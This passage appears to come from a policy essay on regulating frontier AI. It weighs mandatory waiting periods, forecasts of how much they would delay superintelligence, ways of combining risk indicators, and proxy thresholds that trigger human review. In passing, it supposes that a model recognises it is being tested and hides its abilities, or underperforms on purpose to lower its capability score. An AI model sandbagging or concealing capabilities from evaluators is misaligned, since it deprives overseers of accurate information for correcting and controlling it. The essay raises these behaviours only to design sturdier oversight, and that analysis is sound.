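Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the delay is far too short to matter (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and he suspects that six generations is too many, which would make the total smaller. The longer waits are also conditional, since Anthropic won't adopt them without assurance that its competitors will too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do.

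Two forecasts suggest that the gain would be modest even with longer waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, forecast that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's 84. Research continues during a wait because the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could add a year or two. At the rate Gould and Bostock forecast for the 60-day wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for every model.

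Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For 14 days, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland still welcomes the experiment, partly as practice. The two forecasts don't confirm each other, because both use a model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

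A waiting period is clear once it begins, but it also needs a trigger, and "significantly greater capabilities" and "advances the frontier" are as open to argument as the thresholds in the companies' older policies. Lifland's forecast generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A company that improved its models in small steps could argue that no single step was significant and never wait. The drafters could close this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait, so that small steps would add up. Or they could apply the wait to every new model, though this would delay many harmless ones.

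### Combining several indicators

If every indicator is flawed, a rule can use several at once. Suppose there are four, and each has a 5 percent chance of firing when there is no danger and a 70 percent chance of firing when there is. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one indicator's mistake makes another's no more likely. If the rule acts when any one of them fires, the chance of a false alarm is

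1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5 percent

and the chance of detecting a real danger is

1 − 0.3^4 = 99 percent

If all four have to fire, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.05^4, or about one in 160,000, but the chance of detection also falls, to 0.7^4, or 24 percent.

| Rule | False alarm | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5 percent | 70 percent |
| Any one of four | 18.5 percent | 99 percent |
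| At least two of four | 1.4 percent | 92 percent |
| At least three of four | 0.05 percent | 65 percent |
| All four | Almost none | 24 percent |

Requiring two of the four indicators works better on both counts than relying on one. The difference grows with repeated measurement. Over eight quarterly readings with no danger present, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81 percent under the "any one" rule and 11 percent under the "at least two" rule.

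Real indicators are not independent, though. Kaplan's four measures tend to rise together, because better pretraining makes a model more capable overall, and so usually better at both evading monitors and helping researchers. They can also fail together. Suppose that in 20 percent of dangerous cases the model recognises that it is being tested and hides its abilities, so that no indicator fires. If each indicator fires in 87.5 percent of the remaining cases, its overall detection rate is still 70 percent. But the "any one" rule then detects about 80 percent of dangerous cases instead of 99, and adding more indicators of the same kind could not raise its detection rate above 80 percent.

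A trigger rule benefits more from having indicators that fail for different reasons than from having more indicators. Loss and the capability index are a good pair because the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss stayed the same, so a rule that used both would have detected a change that did not show up in loss. Training compute also complements the index. A model could lower its capability score by performing badly on purpose, but this would not change the record of the compute used to train it.

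Companies can also exploit any rule for combining the indicators. If the trigger requires all four, a developer can avoid it by keeping just one from being met, and it would choose the one that is easiest to game, which is loss, according to Kaplan.

### A proxy that forces a review

The objections to proxies are most serious when crossing a threshold means stopping. A proxy can instead trigger a review, in which people weigh the ambiguous evidence. The Frontier Model Forum takes this view of compute thresholds, calling them "at best used as an initial filter", but leaves open how different thresholds should work together. The European Union's rule already works roughly this way. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission may decide that a model below the threshold does pose one.

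In this design, reviewers can correct the proxy's false alarms but not its misses, because they never see a model that wasn't flagged. Suppose that reviewers recognise 80 percent of the dangerous models they see and wrongly condemn 10 percent of the harmless ones. If a loose proxy flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 40 percent of harmless ones, the two steps together catch 76 percent of dangerous models and wrongly condemn 4 percent of harmless ones. If a stricter proxy flags only half of the dangerous models, the two steps catch 40 percent, and even perfect reviewers could not catch more than 50 percent. The proxy should therefore be loose. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations looks too strict for this purpose, now that several frontier models have been trained with less.

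The filter can be loose because a false alarm leads only to a review, not a halt. For the same reason, any one indicator should be enough to trigger a review at this stage. A model could go to review if its training compute passed 10^25, if its loss fell or its capability score rose by a set amount since the last review, or if six months had gone by. A developer could not avoid scrutiny by gaming one of these, and can't game the time limit. The drawback is that competent evaluators may not have enough staff to carry out so many reviews.

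Waiting periods also fit this design because they give reviewers time. A 90-day wait would have covered METR's whole study of Anthropic, but a 14-day wait would have ended before METR had properly begun. A forced review ensures that somebody looks at the evidence by a certain date, without leaving that choice to the developer, but it cannot make the evidence clear.

The rule therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof if the reviewers can't agree. The agency in Amodei's proposal could extend a wait, so there is a middle course between release by default and an open-ended wait, such as one or two fixed-length extensions followed by a published decision. Lifland thinks such contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project still wants the government to have the power to block models, because it thinks trusting companies to weigh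 their own risks would be worse. It would rather slow AI by directly capping the computing power companies use for research, because a cap doesn't require anyone to first prove that a particular model is dangerous.

### Testing the design on past models

Regulators could test the filters on models that already exist. They would need the training compute, loss and capability scores of each important model since GPT-4, which companies could share in confidence. They could then check which models each proxy would have flagged for review, and whether these included the ones that later turned out to need stronger safeguards, such as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra. If a compute threshold of 10^25 operations flags all of these and only a manageable number of harmless models, it is good enough as a filter for now. If it misses some, the rule needs a second indicator. Regulators would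 have to repeat the test every year or so, because the results become outdated as algorithms improve.

To find out how easily developers can game loss, an auditor could ask a team of engineers to raise a model's measured loss as much as possible without weakening the finished model, then ask a second team to work out what the first had done. Gaming would be manageable if the second team usually succeeded, but if it usually failed, a limit on loss would constrain only the developers who were honest.

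The reviews are harder to test. Two panels could separately examine the same confidential evidence and say whether they would let the model go ahead. If they agreed in most cases, a review would add something that no proxy can supply. If they agreed little more often than chance, the reviews in the mixed design would add only paperwork to the delay, and lawmakers would do better to choose the length of the delay directly. Publishing how often reviews led developers to change their plans would also help. A long run of reviews without changes might mean that the models were safe, but if the panels had also been disagreeing, it would more likely mean that unclear cases were being decided in developers' favor.
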